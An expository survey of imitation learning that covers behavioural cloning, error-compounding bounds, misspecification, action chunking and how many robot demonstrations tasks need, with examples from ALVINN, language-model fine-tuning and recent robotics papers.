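# Imitation learning from human demonstrations: what it costs, how much data it needs, and learning from other agents instead

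## What imitation learning is and who can demonstrate

Imitation learning is a family of machine-learning methods in which a system learns to act by copying an expert's behaviour. Older papers often call it learning from demonstration or apprenticeship learning. Engineers use it for robot arms, self-driving cars, video game characters and, under another name, chatbots. In early definitions, the expert was assumed to be human. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), in *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, define the expert more broadly, as any agent that already has the skill, "human or otherwise".

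Imitation learning is appealing mostly because many tasks are easy to show but hard to specify. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) point out in *Principles of Robot Autonomy* that a designer who writes down a score for a robot to maximise can get it wrong in ways that the robot then exploits. Letting the robot learn by trial and error can also be costly or unsafe. A demonstration avoids both problems, but someone has to give it, and how expensive or unreliable imitation learning is depends a good deal on who that is.

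### A cup, a shelf and some vocabulary

A robot arm might be trained to put a cup on a shelf. Ten times a second, its computer receives an *observation* (a camera picture plus the current joint angles) and sends back an *action* (a command such as "raise the gripper one centimetre" or "close the gripper"). The rule that picks the action from the observation is the *policy*, now usually a neural network. The *learner* is the system being trained, and the *expert* is whoever it copies.

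A *demonstration* is a recording of the expert doing the task, normally with each observation paired with the action the expert took. If placing the cup takes twenty seconds and each second yields ten pairs, the recording has 200 pairs, or steps. The number of steps is the task's *horizon*, written H. Clearing a table might have a horizon of several thousand.

A person has no gripper and no motor commands, so people usually demonstrate by *teleoperation*, in which someone drives the robot's arm by remote control while the computer logs what the cameras show and how the arm moves. The expert can also be "a scripted controller or a pre-trained policy" (Santana, 2025, *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*), which produces the same kind of log.

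Textbooks usually write *state* where this account writes *observation*. The state includes everything about the scene, such as the weight of the cup and how firmly the fingers hold it, but a camera shows only part of it. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) note in *Physical AI* that a closed gripper does not prove that a mug is securely grasped. Santana makes up for missing information by giving the policy some recent history along with the current picture.

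Now suppose that the cup stood upright near the middle of the counter in every demonstration, but the learner finds it at the edge with its handle turned to the wall. This difference between the situations in the training data and those the learner meets in use is called *distribution shift* (robotics books often say covariate shift). Here a change in the surroundings caused it, but the learner can also cause it by nudging the cup while reaching for it. The learner then faces a scene that no expert produced and makes further errors, a process known as compounding error.

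### Behavioural cloning

The plainest form of imitation learning is *behavioural cloning*, which treats copying as an ordinary prediction problem. For the cup it goes like this.

First, the engineer records a person teleoperating the arm through, say, 50 placements of 200 steps each. The engineer then splits the recordings into steps and pools them, which gives M = 10,000 pairs of observation and action.

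Next, fit. The engineer chooses a network with adjustable parameters θ and a loss, a number that grows as the network's proposed action departs from the expert's. Training searches for the parameters with the lowest average loss over all the pairs:

$$\theta^* = \arg\min_\theta \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \ell\big(a_j,\, \pi_\theta(s_j)\big)$$

Here $s_j$ is an observation, $a_j$ is the expert's action in response, and $\pi_\theta(s_j)$ is the network's output. When actions are continuous quantities, like gripper movements, a common loss is the squared distance between $\pi_\theta(s_j)$ and $a_j$. When the learner chooses from a fixed set of options, the network outputs a probability for each option, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the expert's choice. Training repeatedly draws a small random batch of pairs and adjusts θ slightly to lower the loss on that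 batch.

In the last step, the network controls the arm without the expert. The network receives a live camera picture and outputs an action, the motors carry it out, and the next picture arrives.

That formula doesn't measure whether the cup ended up on the shelf. A network can match the expert closely on average and still drop the cup if its few large errors fall in the half-second when the fingers close. Also, if half the demonstrations pass a vase on the left and half on the right, the action that minimises squared distance is the average of the two, which goes into the vase.

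The standard derivation treats the pooled pairs as independent, as Santana notes, but neighbouring steps of one recording are nearly identical, so 10,000 pairs hold much less information than 10,000 independent ones would. Independence also fails when the trained policy is used. If a robot arm misses the cup, the mistake changes the camera images that follow, whereas a photo classifier that mislabels one picture has no effect on which picture comes next.

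Still, basic behavioral cloning often works on small tasks. *TeleDex* (2026), a paper on a teleoperation system, reports a test in which a simulated robot had to put a banana and then an orange on a plate. Operators recorded 120 demonstrations. A plain image network learned from camera images and the robot's joint readings, and succeeded in 16 of 20 trials. With so few trials, the true success rate could be anywhere from just under 60% to just over 90%.

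### ALVINN

ALVINN (Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network), the classic early case of imitation learning, steered Carnegie Mellon University's test vehicle, a modified Chevy van, from the late 1980s. Only the later version learned by watching a human driver, though people often cite ALVINN without making that distinction.

*ALVINN* (Pomerleau, 1988) describes a network that learned to follow a road without human demonstrations. Collecting enough real road images seemed too laborious, so a program generated 1,200 artificial ones and labelled each with the curve that would bring the van back to the centre of the road seven metres ahead. In the terms above, the expert was a script. The trained network drove the van along a 400-metre path through a wooded part of the campus at half a metre per second, in good weather.

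Drawing synthetic roads took about six hours of computer time, and a network trained on gentle artificial bends went wrong on a sharp real one. By 1991, as described in *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, Pomerleau was training networks on a person's driving instead. The person drove at about four miles an hour while the computer repeatedly took a camera frame, shrank it to 30 by 32 pixels, paired it with the driver's steering direction, and updated the network. About 50 rounds were enough, which took around five minutes. The network then drove at up to 20 miles an hour, the van's top speed, including on stretches of road that were not used in training. Separate networks, each trained on its own kind of road, drove on a dirt track, a bicycle path, a suburban street and a two-lane highway, for up to half a mile at a time.

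Training on the recordings alone did not work, however, because a competent driver stays in the middle of the road and never shows how to get back there from the verge. Pomerleau had anticipated this in 1988. The fix was to shift each camera frame sideways in software, seven times to the left and seven to the right in steps of 25 centimetres, and compute how the driver's steering would have to change to correct each displacement. Of every 15 training examples, one therefore came from the human and 14 from a program. A long straight stretch could also overwrite what the network had learned about bends, so Pomerleau kept a pool of 200 recent examples and in each round discarded ten that the network already handled well, plus five at random.

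Even this well-known case of learning from a person got much of its data from a machine. This worked because road geometry is simple enough to calculate, whereas nobody has an equally easy formula for how a hand should respond when a cup starts to slip.

### The same procedure with words

In *supervised fine-tuning*, developers take a language model already trained on a large body of text and train it further on example answers, often written by people. This is behavioural cloning under another name. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025), for instance, defines it as behaviour cloning on expert demonstrations.

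These terms apply directly to language models, which produce text one *token* (a word or a piece of one) at a time. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) defines the state as the question plus the answer so far, and the action as the next token. Suppose someone asks how to descale a kettle, and the human writer's answer begins "Fill it with water and vinegar". After "water and", the state is the question plus "Fill it with water and", and the expert's action is "vinegar". If the model gave "vinegar" a probability of 0.1, the loss at that step is −ln 0.1, about 2.3. Training raises the probability, and at 0.9 the loss falls to about 0.1. An answer of 400 tokens is a demonstration with a horizon of 400.

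Imitation learning has the same weakness with text. During training the model always continues text that the human wrote, but in use it continues its own. *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* (2026) uses the field's term for the training condition, "teacher-forced". As with a driver who never leaves the middle of the road, the demonstrations don't show how to recover from the learner's own mistakes. Text is easier in one respect, because a chosen token is always added as chosen, while a physical action can fail.

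*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioners' account of training language models, reports that imitation taught a search agent the format of its tools, which the agent would not have invented unaided. It also says that imitation can teach only what someone can demonstrate, and that an imitator can at best match its demonstrator. The last claim is a little too strong as a general rule. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis agree that pure imitation is not usually meant to outperform the expert, but they list methods that try to do so by adding some way of correcting the expert's mistakes.

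### Two neighbours

*Reinforcement learning* trains by trial and error on a reward signal. The arm would try different movements and get a point whenever the cup stood on the shelf. This requires no demonstrations, but it does require the reward signal and a great many attempts.

*Inverse reinforcement learning* infers from demonstrations the reward that the expert seems to be pursuing (such as one for keeping the cup upright and spilling nothing), then trains a policy to maximize it. Many rewards fit the same behaviour, including a useless one that is zero everywhere.

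### Who demonstrates, and how the learner meets the expert

Most ways to get demonstrations can be classified by who or what the expert is and how the learner has access to it. The expert may be a person, a scripted program or a trained model. The learner may get recordings made beforehand, act for itself while the expert corrects it, or only watch the expert from outside.

| Expert | Recordings | Live correction | Watching from outside |
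|---|---|---|---|
| A person | drives the arm by remote control, or writes model answers | takes over when the arm goes wrong, or names the right move | puts cups on shelves by hand, on video |
| A scripted program | places the cup thousands of times in a simulator | computes the right move from wherever the arm has got to | leads the way through a simulated world |
| A trained model | writes answers for another model to copy | scores each token of the other model's attempt | does the task in a world it shares with the learner |

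Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis argue that a program that already does the job can be worth copying because such programs are often slow, use a lot of memory and are tied to particular cases, while a trained network answers in a fixed time and may handle cases the program practically could not. A trained model can also be the demonstrator, and it can provide probabilities as well as choices. For example, a human driver's record shows only that the driver turned right, while a model can assign 80% to right and 20% to left. Training on such probabilities is the classic form of distillation.

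Of the kinds of demonstration in the table, *first-person* demonstrations are the easiest to learn from, because they are recorded from the learner's own viewpoint and in its own actions. (*Learning from Observation*, by Burnwal, Mehta and colleagues (2025), applies the term to anything seen from the learner's viewpoint, with or without actions.) When a person teleoperates a robot arm, each camera image is one the arm could see again, and each action is a command its motors can carry out. Behavioural cloning can therefore be applied without first converting the images or actions.

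Demonstrations filmed from outside lack that convenience. A video of a woman shelving a cup shows her hand from across the room and contains no motor commands. The learner has to work out what the scene would look like from its own camera and which of its own movements would have the same effect. *Third-Person Imitation Learning* (2017) did this without a list of matching states, but in very simple simulated tasks such as balancing a pendulum. Burnwal and colleagues still call outside demonstrations more practical to collect, because of what first-person ones require.

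First-person data must come from a machine that responds to actions in the same way as the learner. A robot with a low speed limit, for example, cannot learn by repeating the commands of a fast one. When the expert is human, every hour of recording also occupies both a robot and a person. The newsletter Construction Physics says expense is probably the biggest drawback of teleoperation. It also calls the work clumsy, since operators often cannot feel what the gripper is touching and only a fraction of what they record is useful. A program that drives a simulated arm can also produce first-person data, without an operator, if the simulation is accurate enough for the task.

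Language models started with a large stock of human demonstrations, because existing text already records the action the model learns, which is producing one token after another. Construction Physics puts the training text of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, at about 300 billion tokens, and cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the world holds some 300 trillion tokens of usable text. Robotics has no comparable public stock of recordings.

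## Why an imitator drifts away from its expert

A cloned policy is trained on situations its expert reached, but in use it must act in situations that its own actions led to. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that in the worst case the extra error from this mismatch grows with the square of the task's length. Researchers long took this as the main reason to distrust cloning on long tasks, but work since 2024 has made it much clearer which learners come close to that worst case.

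### One mistake in a hundred steps

Suppose a learner, tested on the expert's states, picks a different action from the expert at a fraction ε of the steps, averaged over a task of H steps. Its loss is the number of steps lost, so each step adds at most 1.

The chances of a mistake at each step add up to εH over the run, so the chance that a run contains any mistake at all is at most εH. Until its first mistake, the learner has done exactly what the expert would have done and has lost nothing by comparison. Afterwards it may be somewhere that no demonstration covers, and at worst it loses every remaining step, of which there are at most H. The expected loss is therefore at most

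$$\varepsilon H \times H = \varepsilon H^2.$$

With ε = 0.01 and H = 100, this comes to 100 steps, which is the whole task. A learner that always errs on the first step and never on any other has an average error rate of 0.01, yet it loses all 100 steps if nothing can undo that first error.

More often the errors are spread out. If the learner has a 1% chance of a mistake at every step, about 63% of 100-step runs (1 − 0.99^100) contain at least one mistake. If it never recovers from a mistake, it loses about 37 steps in an average run, whereas someone looking only at the training error would expect it to lose one.

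The quadratic growth is easier to see in short tasks. At the same error rate, a learner that never recovers loses about half a step on average in a ten-step task and two steps in a twenty-step task, so doubling the length nearly quadruples the loss. Growth slows in long tasks because a run cannot lose more steps than it has. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives the bound as the smaller of H and εH², where H is the task length and ε is the error rate.

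Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, point out that no general argument can improve on the quadratic bound, because some problems reach it. In an older sequence-prediction example they cite, one mistake makes every later answer wrong until another mistake makes the answers right again. At an error rate of 0.01, their formula gives about 29 wrong answers in a sequence of 100.

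### When a mistake can be undone

The same 2011 paper gives a much smaller bound for a learner whose error rate is ε on the states it reaches itself. Let u be the most that a single wrong action can add to the remaining cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Then the learner's extra cost is at most uεH, which grows in proportion to the horizon.

In a run that the learner begins and the expert finishes, moving the handover one step later gives the learner one more action. That action differs from the expert's with probability ε, and when it does, it makes the result worse by at most u. Moving the handover from the start of the task to the end takes H such changes, so on average the learner does worse than the expert by at most uεH.

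The bound depends on u. If an expert needs three extra steps to straighten a cup that the learner has nudged, u is 3, and the learner in the example above loses at most 3 steps out of 100. If the cup can fall off the counter and break, u can be as large as the rest of the task, and the bound is back at εH². The learner also has to keep its error rate low in states the expert would never have reached, which is why Ross and colleagues proposed DAgger, in which the expert labels the states that the learner reaches. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* proves that, without an assumption such as recoverability, no algorithm beats the H² barrier in the worst case, even one that can question the expert during training, as DAgger does.

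### Counting whole runs instead of steps

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, found that much of the quadratic growth in error came from the choice of loss and from how earlier papers calculated the error. They studied cloning with the log loss, the negative log-probability of the expert's action, which supervised fine-tuning also uses. Summed over a demonstration, this loss measures how improbable the expert's whole sequence of actions is under the policy. Minimising it therefore selects the policy that makes the recorded demonstrations most probable, a method statisticians understand well.

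The resulting guarantee holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

$$D^2_{\mathrm{Hel}}\big(P^{\hat\pi}, P^{\pi^*}\big) \le \frac{2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

On the right, n is the number of demonstrations, each a complete run. Π is the policy class, the set of all policies the learner could end up with, and |Π| is its size. δ is the accepted risk of drawing an unlucky set of demonstrations. On the left, $P^{\hat\pi}$ gives the probability of each possible run when the learner acts, and $P^{\pi^*}$ does the same for the expert. D²_Hel, the squared Hellinger distance, measures how far apart they are. It is the sum, over all possible runs, of the squared difference between the square roots of the two probabilities. It is 0 if the learner and expert behave identically and 2 if they have no run in common.

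The horizon does not appear anywhere in the formula. With a million candidate policies, 1,000 demonstrations and δ = 0.05, the distance is at most about 0.034, whether the task has a hundred steps or ten thousand. For an expert that always does the same thing in the same state, Foster and colleagues then show that the learner's expected reward falls short of the expert's by at most 4R times this distance, where R is the largest total reward that a run can earn. If success earns one point and failure none, the learner in this example succeeds at most about 14 percentage points less often than its expert. (Real networks have far more than a million possible settings, so a practical calculation needs some other measure of the size of Π.)

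The H drops out because the proof bounds the error over whole runs. The learner's shortfall is at most R times the probability that it disagrees with the expert anywhere in a run. This probability is the same over the expert's runs as over the learner's, because both pass through the same states until they first disagree. The older argument multiplied an estimated per-step error rate by H. But steps within a run depend on each other, and the best general guarantee for the per-step rate doesn't improve as runs get longer, so this multiplication added a factor of H that the log loss avoids.

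A learner that errs at 1% of steps will still spoil about 63% of its hundred-step runs. But demonstrations of a longer task contain more steps, and a single network that controls every step learns from all of them. With a fixed number of demonstrations, the chance of a spoiled run therefore need not rise with the length of the task.

The result rests on several assumptions:

- The policy class contains the expert, so that some setting of the network would reproduce the expert exactly.
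- Rewards are normalised, meaning that the total for a run stays between 0 and R however long the run is. If every step can earn a point, R equals H, and the loss grows linearly with the horizon.
- The demonstrations are clean: independent runs of the expert itself, with each action recorded as the expert chose it.
- The size of the policy class, as measured by log|Π|, does not grow with H. A single network used at every step normally meets this condition. A separate policy for each step does not, and with a point available at each step it brings back the H².

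An expert who acts partly at random slows learning down and can also bring back the quadratic growth.

Foster and colleagues tested the prediction using trained networks as experts. The learners had the same design as the experts, which guaranteed that they could represent them. In Walker2d, where a simulated stick figure walks by moving its joints, and in the Atari game Beamrider, the learner's shortfall did not grow with the horizon. In a third test, a language model had to close a string of open brackets in the right order, and its errors were larger for longer strings. They attribute this to the expert itself having to be more complicated for longer strings, and a rough measure of its network's complexity did rise with string length.

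Under these assumptions, live access to the expert therefore gives no general improvement over log-loss cloning. It can still help in particular cases, and the paper constructs one, a two-step task in which the expert's first action is very hard to imitate but any error is easy to repair at the second step. A learner that gets corrections can skip the hard first action, which it would have to learn if it had only recordings.

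### A learner that cannot match its expert

Of the assumptions above, the one that fails most often in practice is probably that the learner can reproduce the expert. This failure, which statisticians call misspecification, can happen because a small network lacks the capacity to copy a large one, or because a policy that receives only the current camera frame cannot copy someone who remembers the previous ten seconds.

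Song, Rohatgi and colleagues (2025), in *To Distill or Decide?*, tested this by training a simulated two-legged walker, dog and humanoid to move. The experts could read the simulator's exact state, including speeds, while the learners had only the last three observations. The horizon ranged from 50 to 450 steps. Even with total reward rescaled to a fixed range and differences in prediction error divided out, the clones fell further behind their experts as the horizon grew. So did learners trained with DAgger, but less steeply. Since Foster and colleagues had seen little such growth in similar tasks where the learner could represent the expert, Song and colleagues suggest that misspecification "may be the more fundamental source" of the dependence on horizon. The two papers used different tasks and training methods, so the comparison is suggestive more than decisive, but theory supports the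 same conclusion.

*Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) supplies that theory for language models as well as robots. If the best policy available to the learner is at a squared distance of ε² from the expert, ordinary log-loss training over H steps can return a policy whose squared distance is of the order of ε²H. A best available error of 0.0001 could therefore become something like 0.1 over 1,000 tokens. Changing the loss doesn't remove the problem, because any method that adds up a loss for each step can have its error multiplied by a factor proportional to H, including methods that query the expert live.

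The demonstrations contain enough information to avoid the growth. A known statistical estimator avoids it, but has to solve an optimisation problem that is impractical at any useful size. For one simple family of models, Rohatgi and colleagues prove, under a standard assumption from cryptography, that no efficient algorithm can come close to matching that estimator. Their efficient methods can divide the factor of H by a constant, at least when there are only two possible tokens.

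A restricted view does more harm when the world is more random. If a body moves predictably, a few noisy observations in a row usually pin down where it is. Song and colleagues construct the opposite extreme, in which the state is reshuffled at random at every step and the sensor gives a wrong reading with probability δ. Old observations carry no information about the present state, and the learner's runs diverge from the expert's at a rate that grows like δH, however much memory the learner has.

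### Actions on a continuous scale

The log-loss result also depends on the learner being able to match the expert's choices exactly, which is possible when the choices are discrete. A language model does this when it picks the expert's token, and a game player does it by pressing the same button. But a robot's steering angle or joint speed practically never equals the expert's to the last decimal. A learner that is always off by a tiny amount is as far as possible from a predictable expert by the measures that Foster and colleagues use. It makes a small error at every step instead of an occasional one, and the effect of these errors depends on whether the system shrinks or amplifies them.

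A one-millimetre error that grows by a tenth at every step reaches almost 14 metres after 100 steps. If errors instead shrink by a tenth per step, the total never exceeds a centimetre, even when a new one-millimetre error is added at every step. Engineers call the second kind of system stable, and one would expect imitation to be safe there.

In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) prove that an imitator's errors in use can be larger than its errors on the expert's data by a factor that grows exponentially with the horizon. This can happen to any smooth, predictable imitator in the problems they construct, even though the expert is also smooth and predictable and the system is stable both when left alone and under the expert's control.

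The proof considers two possible worlds, each with its own expert. The learner has too few demonstrations to tell which world it is in. Each expert's actions keep its own world stable but would destabilise the other. The learner could avoid this by doing nothing, since both worlds are stable on their own, but then it would not be imitating either expert. Any smooth compromise that imitates well destabilises one of the two worlds, where small errors then grow. Because the argument is about what the learner can know, it applies to every method that learns from demonstrations alone, including inverse reinforcement learning if the learner can't try out actions.

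In a simulation of such a system, the clones ended up worse than a controller that did nothing and even one that issued random commands. Those controllers made larger errors at the start, but their errors did not accumulate.

This is a worst case constructed for the proof. In Foster and colleagues' experiment on Walker2d, which also has continuous actions, the clones' error did not grow with the horizon. The proof also does not cover policies whose randomness varies with the state, such as diffusion policies (networks that produce an action by gradually removing noise from a random guess), or policies that commit to several actions at once, so these may avoid the exponential growth. Plain cloning avoids it too if the expert's runs are spread widely enough around their usual path. But if the system is unstable when left alone, no policy design helps, because Simchowitz and colleagues show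 that the error of any algorithm that learns only from the expert's runs can then grow exponentially.

### Committing to several actions at once

Most current robot policies use *action chunking*. The network predicts a sequence of actions from one observation, perhaps half a second's worth, and the robot carries out some or all of it before looking again. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2026) describes it as "largely undisputed" that chunking improves cloned policies, even though the robot acts without new observations in the meantime. Researchers disagree about why it helps, which matters in practice because a robot that looks less often reacts more slowly.

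Carrying out actions in chunks, without reacting to new observations partway through, may help because it limits drift. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) prove in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* that if the system is stable when left alone, long enough chunks prevent errors from growing exponentially. A learned policy that reacts to every tiny deviation can amplify it, but during a chunk the system's own stability damps it. The chunks can be fairly short, but the robot has to carry them out. Predicting ten actions and using only the first gives no protection. Stability is a realistic condition for an arm that takes target positions as commands, because a low-level controller keeps pulling the arm towards its target.

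A year later Lazzati and colleagues tried to separate the possible causes. They trained policies that choose a fresh action at every step, as an ordinary clone does, but from a picture several steps old. Such a policy makes just as many decisions as an ordinary clone, so if chunking worked by reducing the number of decisions, the old picture should not help. These are the success rates, in percent, with the best delay or chunk length for each benchmark:

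| Task | One action, current picture | Chunk of actions | One action, older picture | One action, picture of random age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libero-90 (90 household tasks) | 68.9 | 89.2 | 94.0 | 93.6 |
| Robomimic Square | 69.0 | 85.4 | 80.8 | 82.4 |
| Robomimic Tool Hang | 28.0 | 75.2 | 51.6 | 71.8 |
| Robomimic Transport | 3.3 | 12.6 | 7.9 | 12.1 |

Using the old picture worked better than chunking on Libero-90, but recovered only part of chunking's gain on the harder Robomimic tasks. Picking the picture's age at random at each step recovered most of the rest on Tool Hang and Transport, but only about a third of it on Square. The authors conclude that chunking partly works like an ensemble, a group of predictors whose errors tend to cancel, because a chunked network learns to predict each action from many moments.

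Their explanation of why old pictures help partly agrees with Zhang and colleagues. An earlier observation was made when the robot had drifted less, so it looks more like the training data. In the worst case they analyse, a single-action clone's error can grow by a factor on the order of 2^H. Chunks or delays of length k reduce this to the order of (k+1)^(H/k). For H = 100 and k = 10, the factor falls from about 10^30 to about 26 billion, which is still too large to be a useful guarantee but shows how strong the effect can be. If each command is an absolute position, the error grows only quadratically even without chunks or delays, and using either divides that growth by k.

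The other part of the explanation is how people demonstrate. In one Libero task, the operator lowers the gripper to a drawer handle, waits for several steps, apparently to make sure of the grip, and then pulls. The image hardly changes during the wait, so a policy that receives only the current image cannot distinguish the start of the wait from the end. It learns to assign some probability to waiting and some to pulling. A policy that uses an older image, or plans the whole pause as one chunk, can reproduce the pause.

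Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, make this their main explanation. They call an expert *Markovian* if its actions depend only on the current state, and argue that people never are, because they remember, count and plan. On four simulated tasks, they trained policies that saw two frames at a time and varied how many actions the robot carried out before looking again. With human demonstrations, a moderate number worked best. With a scripted Markovian expert, looking after every action was best or nearly so on all four tasks. They then added hidden pauses and repeated alignment movements to the script for one task, screwing a leg into a table top, and carrying out several actions between looks was again better than looking after each one.

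The failures fit the explanation. Robots that took a new observation at every step kept realigning the table leg until time ran out, because two frames did not show how many attempts they had already made.

A longer memory removed most of the need for blind execution. With 1,000 demonstrations from the script with hidden pauses, policies that saw 12 to 20 frames and executed fewer than four actions at a time reached 93.2% success, slightly better than the 90.6% of the best two-frame policy. Eight frames of memory also did better than two on two physical tasks, shaking a single pill out of a bottle and working a slip of paper into a tight bag, and the best number of steps to execute blind fell from eight to two. These physical results come from only 20 trials per setting.

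Zhang and colleagues' results on Tool Hang directly conflict with the memory explanation. Chunking still helped there with a predictable, Markovian expert and a learner that could see the full state, so neither memory nor hidden information should have mattered. Zeng and colleagues suggest two possible reasons, but tested neither on that task. The benefit may have come from the learner having little data, which makes drift worse. It may also have come from keeping only the expert's successes, about 70% of its attempts, which makes the remaining data depend on more than the current state. Drift and human memory can both contribute, and their relative importance seems to depend on the amount of data. With a few hundred human demonstrations or more, memory looks like the larger problem.

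### Cues that accompany an action without causing it

If people act on what they remember, showing the learner more of the past should help. But most engineers have avoided this for years, and most cloned robot policies see only one or two frames. Zeng and colleagues attribute the habit to *causal confusion*, a problem de Haan and colleagues described in 2019. A clone learns whatever predicts the expert's action in the recordings, even though some of the best predictors don't cause that action.

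Suppose a driver brakes at a red light for 30 seconds and then drives off, recorded at ten steps a second. An imitator that sees the previous action can learn to repeat it, which is right at all 300 steps of the wait and wrong only once, when the light turns green. Its training error is tiny, but once it has stopped, it never moves again. Without the previous action, it would have had to look at the light. The extra input therefore lowers the error on the recordings but makes the driving worse.

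Hiding past actions from the learner is one precaution. Song and colleagues, following common practice, gave their learners only recent observations. This doesn't fully solve the problem, because a learner can still infer from a few frames of a stationary car that the brake was on.

Policies with long histories can also perform poorly because they have too little data. Lazzati and colleagues also report that such policies usually perform badly, but they attribute this to the number of possible histories, which grows exponentially with length, so a given set of demonstrations covers a smaller share of them. The table-leg experiments support this explanation to some extent. With 200 scripted demonstrations, long-memory policies still did poorly when they took a new observation after every few actions, but with 1,000 they performed best of all.

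### What more demonstrations cure

More demonstrations of the usual kind fix errors caused by too little data. In Foster and colleagues' bound, doubling the number of demonstrations halves the distance to the expert. The table-leg task shows the same effect. With 100 demonstrations from the Markovian script, the learner did best when it carried out four actions at a time, which suggests that drift was hurting it. With 200 or more, it did best carrying out one action at a time, and going up to 1,000 demonstrations changed little.

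More demonstrations do not fix misspecification, which occurs when the learner cannot represent the expert's policy. The error bound that Rohatgi and colleagues study has two parts. The first comes from limited data and shrinks to zero as demonstrations accumulate. The second is the error of the best policy the learner can represent, multiplied by a factor that can grow with the horizon. More data does not reduce this second part, but a larger network, a longer memory or another camera might.

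Expert corrections can fail when they share a flaw with the original demonstrations. In each of three rounds, Zeng and colleagues found where failed attempts went wrong, had the expert finish from those points, and trained on 40 of these corrections. This fixed missed insertions and screwing errors, but policies trained on the expert with hidden pauses still realigned endlessly, because the corrections contained hidden pauses too.

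More data also won't fix causal confusion if the cue and the cause always occur together. Another thousand recordings of ordinary red lights would only confirm that a driver who is braking keeps braking. The recordings have to include moments when the cue occurs without the cause, such as when a car is standing at a green light with its brake on and the driver then sets off.

Unstable systems also need a different kind of recording. Zhang and colleagues recommend adding small random jolts to the robot's movements while the expert is in control, and recording the expert's intended action without the jolt. The data then include examples of the expert getting back on course, much as Pomerleau's shifted road images provided examples of recovery for ALVINN. Some runs should have no jolts, because a learner trained only on disturbed runs may learn a slightly displaced path. In a simulated running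 task, this method did about as well as procedures that repeatedly return to the expert, and all the recording was finished before training began.

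## Estimating how many demonstrations a task needs

Published figures range from about ten demonstrations to tens of thousands. No formula gives the number in advance, because the error bounds in the previous section contain quantities that nobody can measure for a real network. Engineers instead estimate it by deciding what the policy must cope with, recording a pilot set, training on growing portions of it, and extending the resulting curve to the success rate they want. They then check the finished policy with test runs.

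### Fixing the conditions of use

A demonstration count applies only to a specific task. Putting one cup on one shelf in a laboratory is a different task from putting any cup on any shelf in a stranger's kitchen. An estimate should specify the places, objects, tolerance, speed and criteria for success, as well as the cameras and neural network, because each can change the number severalfold.

Sartor and Thompson (2024), in *Neural Scaling Laws in Robotics*, give a rough idea of how much more data a robot needs in unfamiliar conditions. They searched 327 papers for experiments that varied the amount of data, and fitted a power law to each experiment. In this law, the failure rate above some floor is proportional to the amount of data raised to a negative exponent. The exponent averaged −0.389 in conditions the robot had seen in training and −0.155 in conditions it had not. With those exponents,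 halving the failure rate above the floor takes about 6 times as much data in familiar conditions and nearly 90 times as much in new ones.

These averages are probably somewhat optimistic. Sartor and Thompson kept only exponents between −1 and 0, which leaves out experiments where extra data made performance worse, and many of the curves had only three points. The best success rate in each experiment averaged 67%.

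### Places and objects count more than repetitions

Most of those experiments counted demonstrations, but repeating a task in one room prepares a robot poorly for other rooms. Lin, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, separated the effect of adding demonstrations from the effect of adding rooms. They recorded over 40,000 demonstrations and ran the trained policies more than 15,000 times on a real robot arm. Their demonstrators used a hand-held gripper with a camera, so recording required no robot.

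The two main tasks were pouring from a bottle into a mug and placing a computer mouse on its pad. For each task, the team visited 32 environments, used a different object in each, and made 120 demonstrations per environment-object pair. They then trained separate policies on 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 pairs, varying the share of demonstrations used from a small fraction to all of them. They tested every policy in eight new environments with new objects. A tester gave up to three points for each step of the task without knowing which policy was running.

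Adding more environment-object pairs helped throughout. On the mouse task, the average score rose from 0.13 out of 1 with one pair to 0.92 with 32, and the remaining gap to a perfect score followed a rough power law in the number of pairs. Adding demonstrations for each pair stopped helping at about 50 per pair, with scores levelling off at about 400 demonstrations for 8 pairs, 800 for 16 and 1,600 for 32. In a separate set with four objects in each of 16 environments, pouring scored 0.76 with 200 demonstrations and 0.73 with 6,400. The extra objects also hardly helped once there were 16 environments, so Lin and colleagues recommend going to a new place each time and bringing one new object.

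Their recipe is therefore 32 pairs with 50 demonstrations each, or 1,600 in all. About a tenth of their recordings failed in processing, so getting 1,600 usable demonstrations would take nearly 1,800 recordings. They also tried the recipe on folding towels and unplugging chargers, and four people recorded all the demonstrations for these two tasks in one afternoon. Success rates in new environments were 85% for pouring, 92.5% for the mouse, 87.5% for towels and 90% for chargers. Pouring never failed in four of the eight environments but worked in only two of five attempts in another.

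I would not apply the figure of 1,600 to a harder task, and Lin and colleagues expect dexterous work to need more than 50 demonstrations per pair. The 1,600 figure also depends on the network they used. With the same pouring data, an image network pretrained on other pictures scored 0.90, a smaller version of it scored 0.66, and one trained from scratch scored 0.03.

Black and colleagues (2025), in *π0.5*, tested whether training on data from more homes helps robots work in unfamiliar ones. Their wheeled robots had to put dishes in a sink, pack items into a drawer, put away laundry and make a bed. The researchers trained models on recordings from 3, 12, 22, 53, 82 or 104 locations, adjusting the training so that each model learned from the same number of distinct samples. Performance in unfamiliar mock homes generally improved with the number of locations. The 104-location model did about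 as well as a control model trained on data from the test homes.

All these models were first trained on a lot of other data, including data from other kinds of robots. When Black and colleagues removed that earlier training, performance was much worse, even for a model trained on data from the test homes. So 104 homes probably won't be enough for a team that starts with an untrained network.

Varied demonstrations also take longer to collect than repeated ones. *HubEgo-100K* (Amirian, Sprecher and colleagues, 2026) notes that 50 collectors took 12 months to record DROID, a large robot dataset with 350 hours of demonstrations in 564 scenes.

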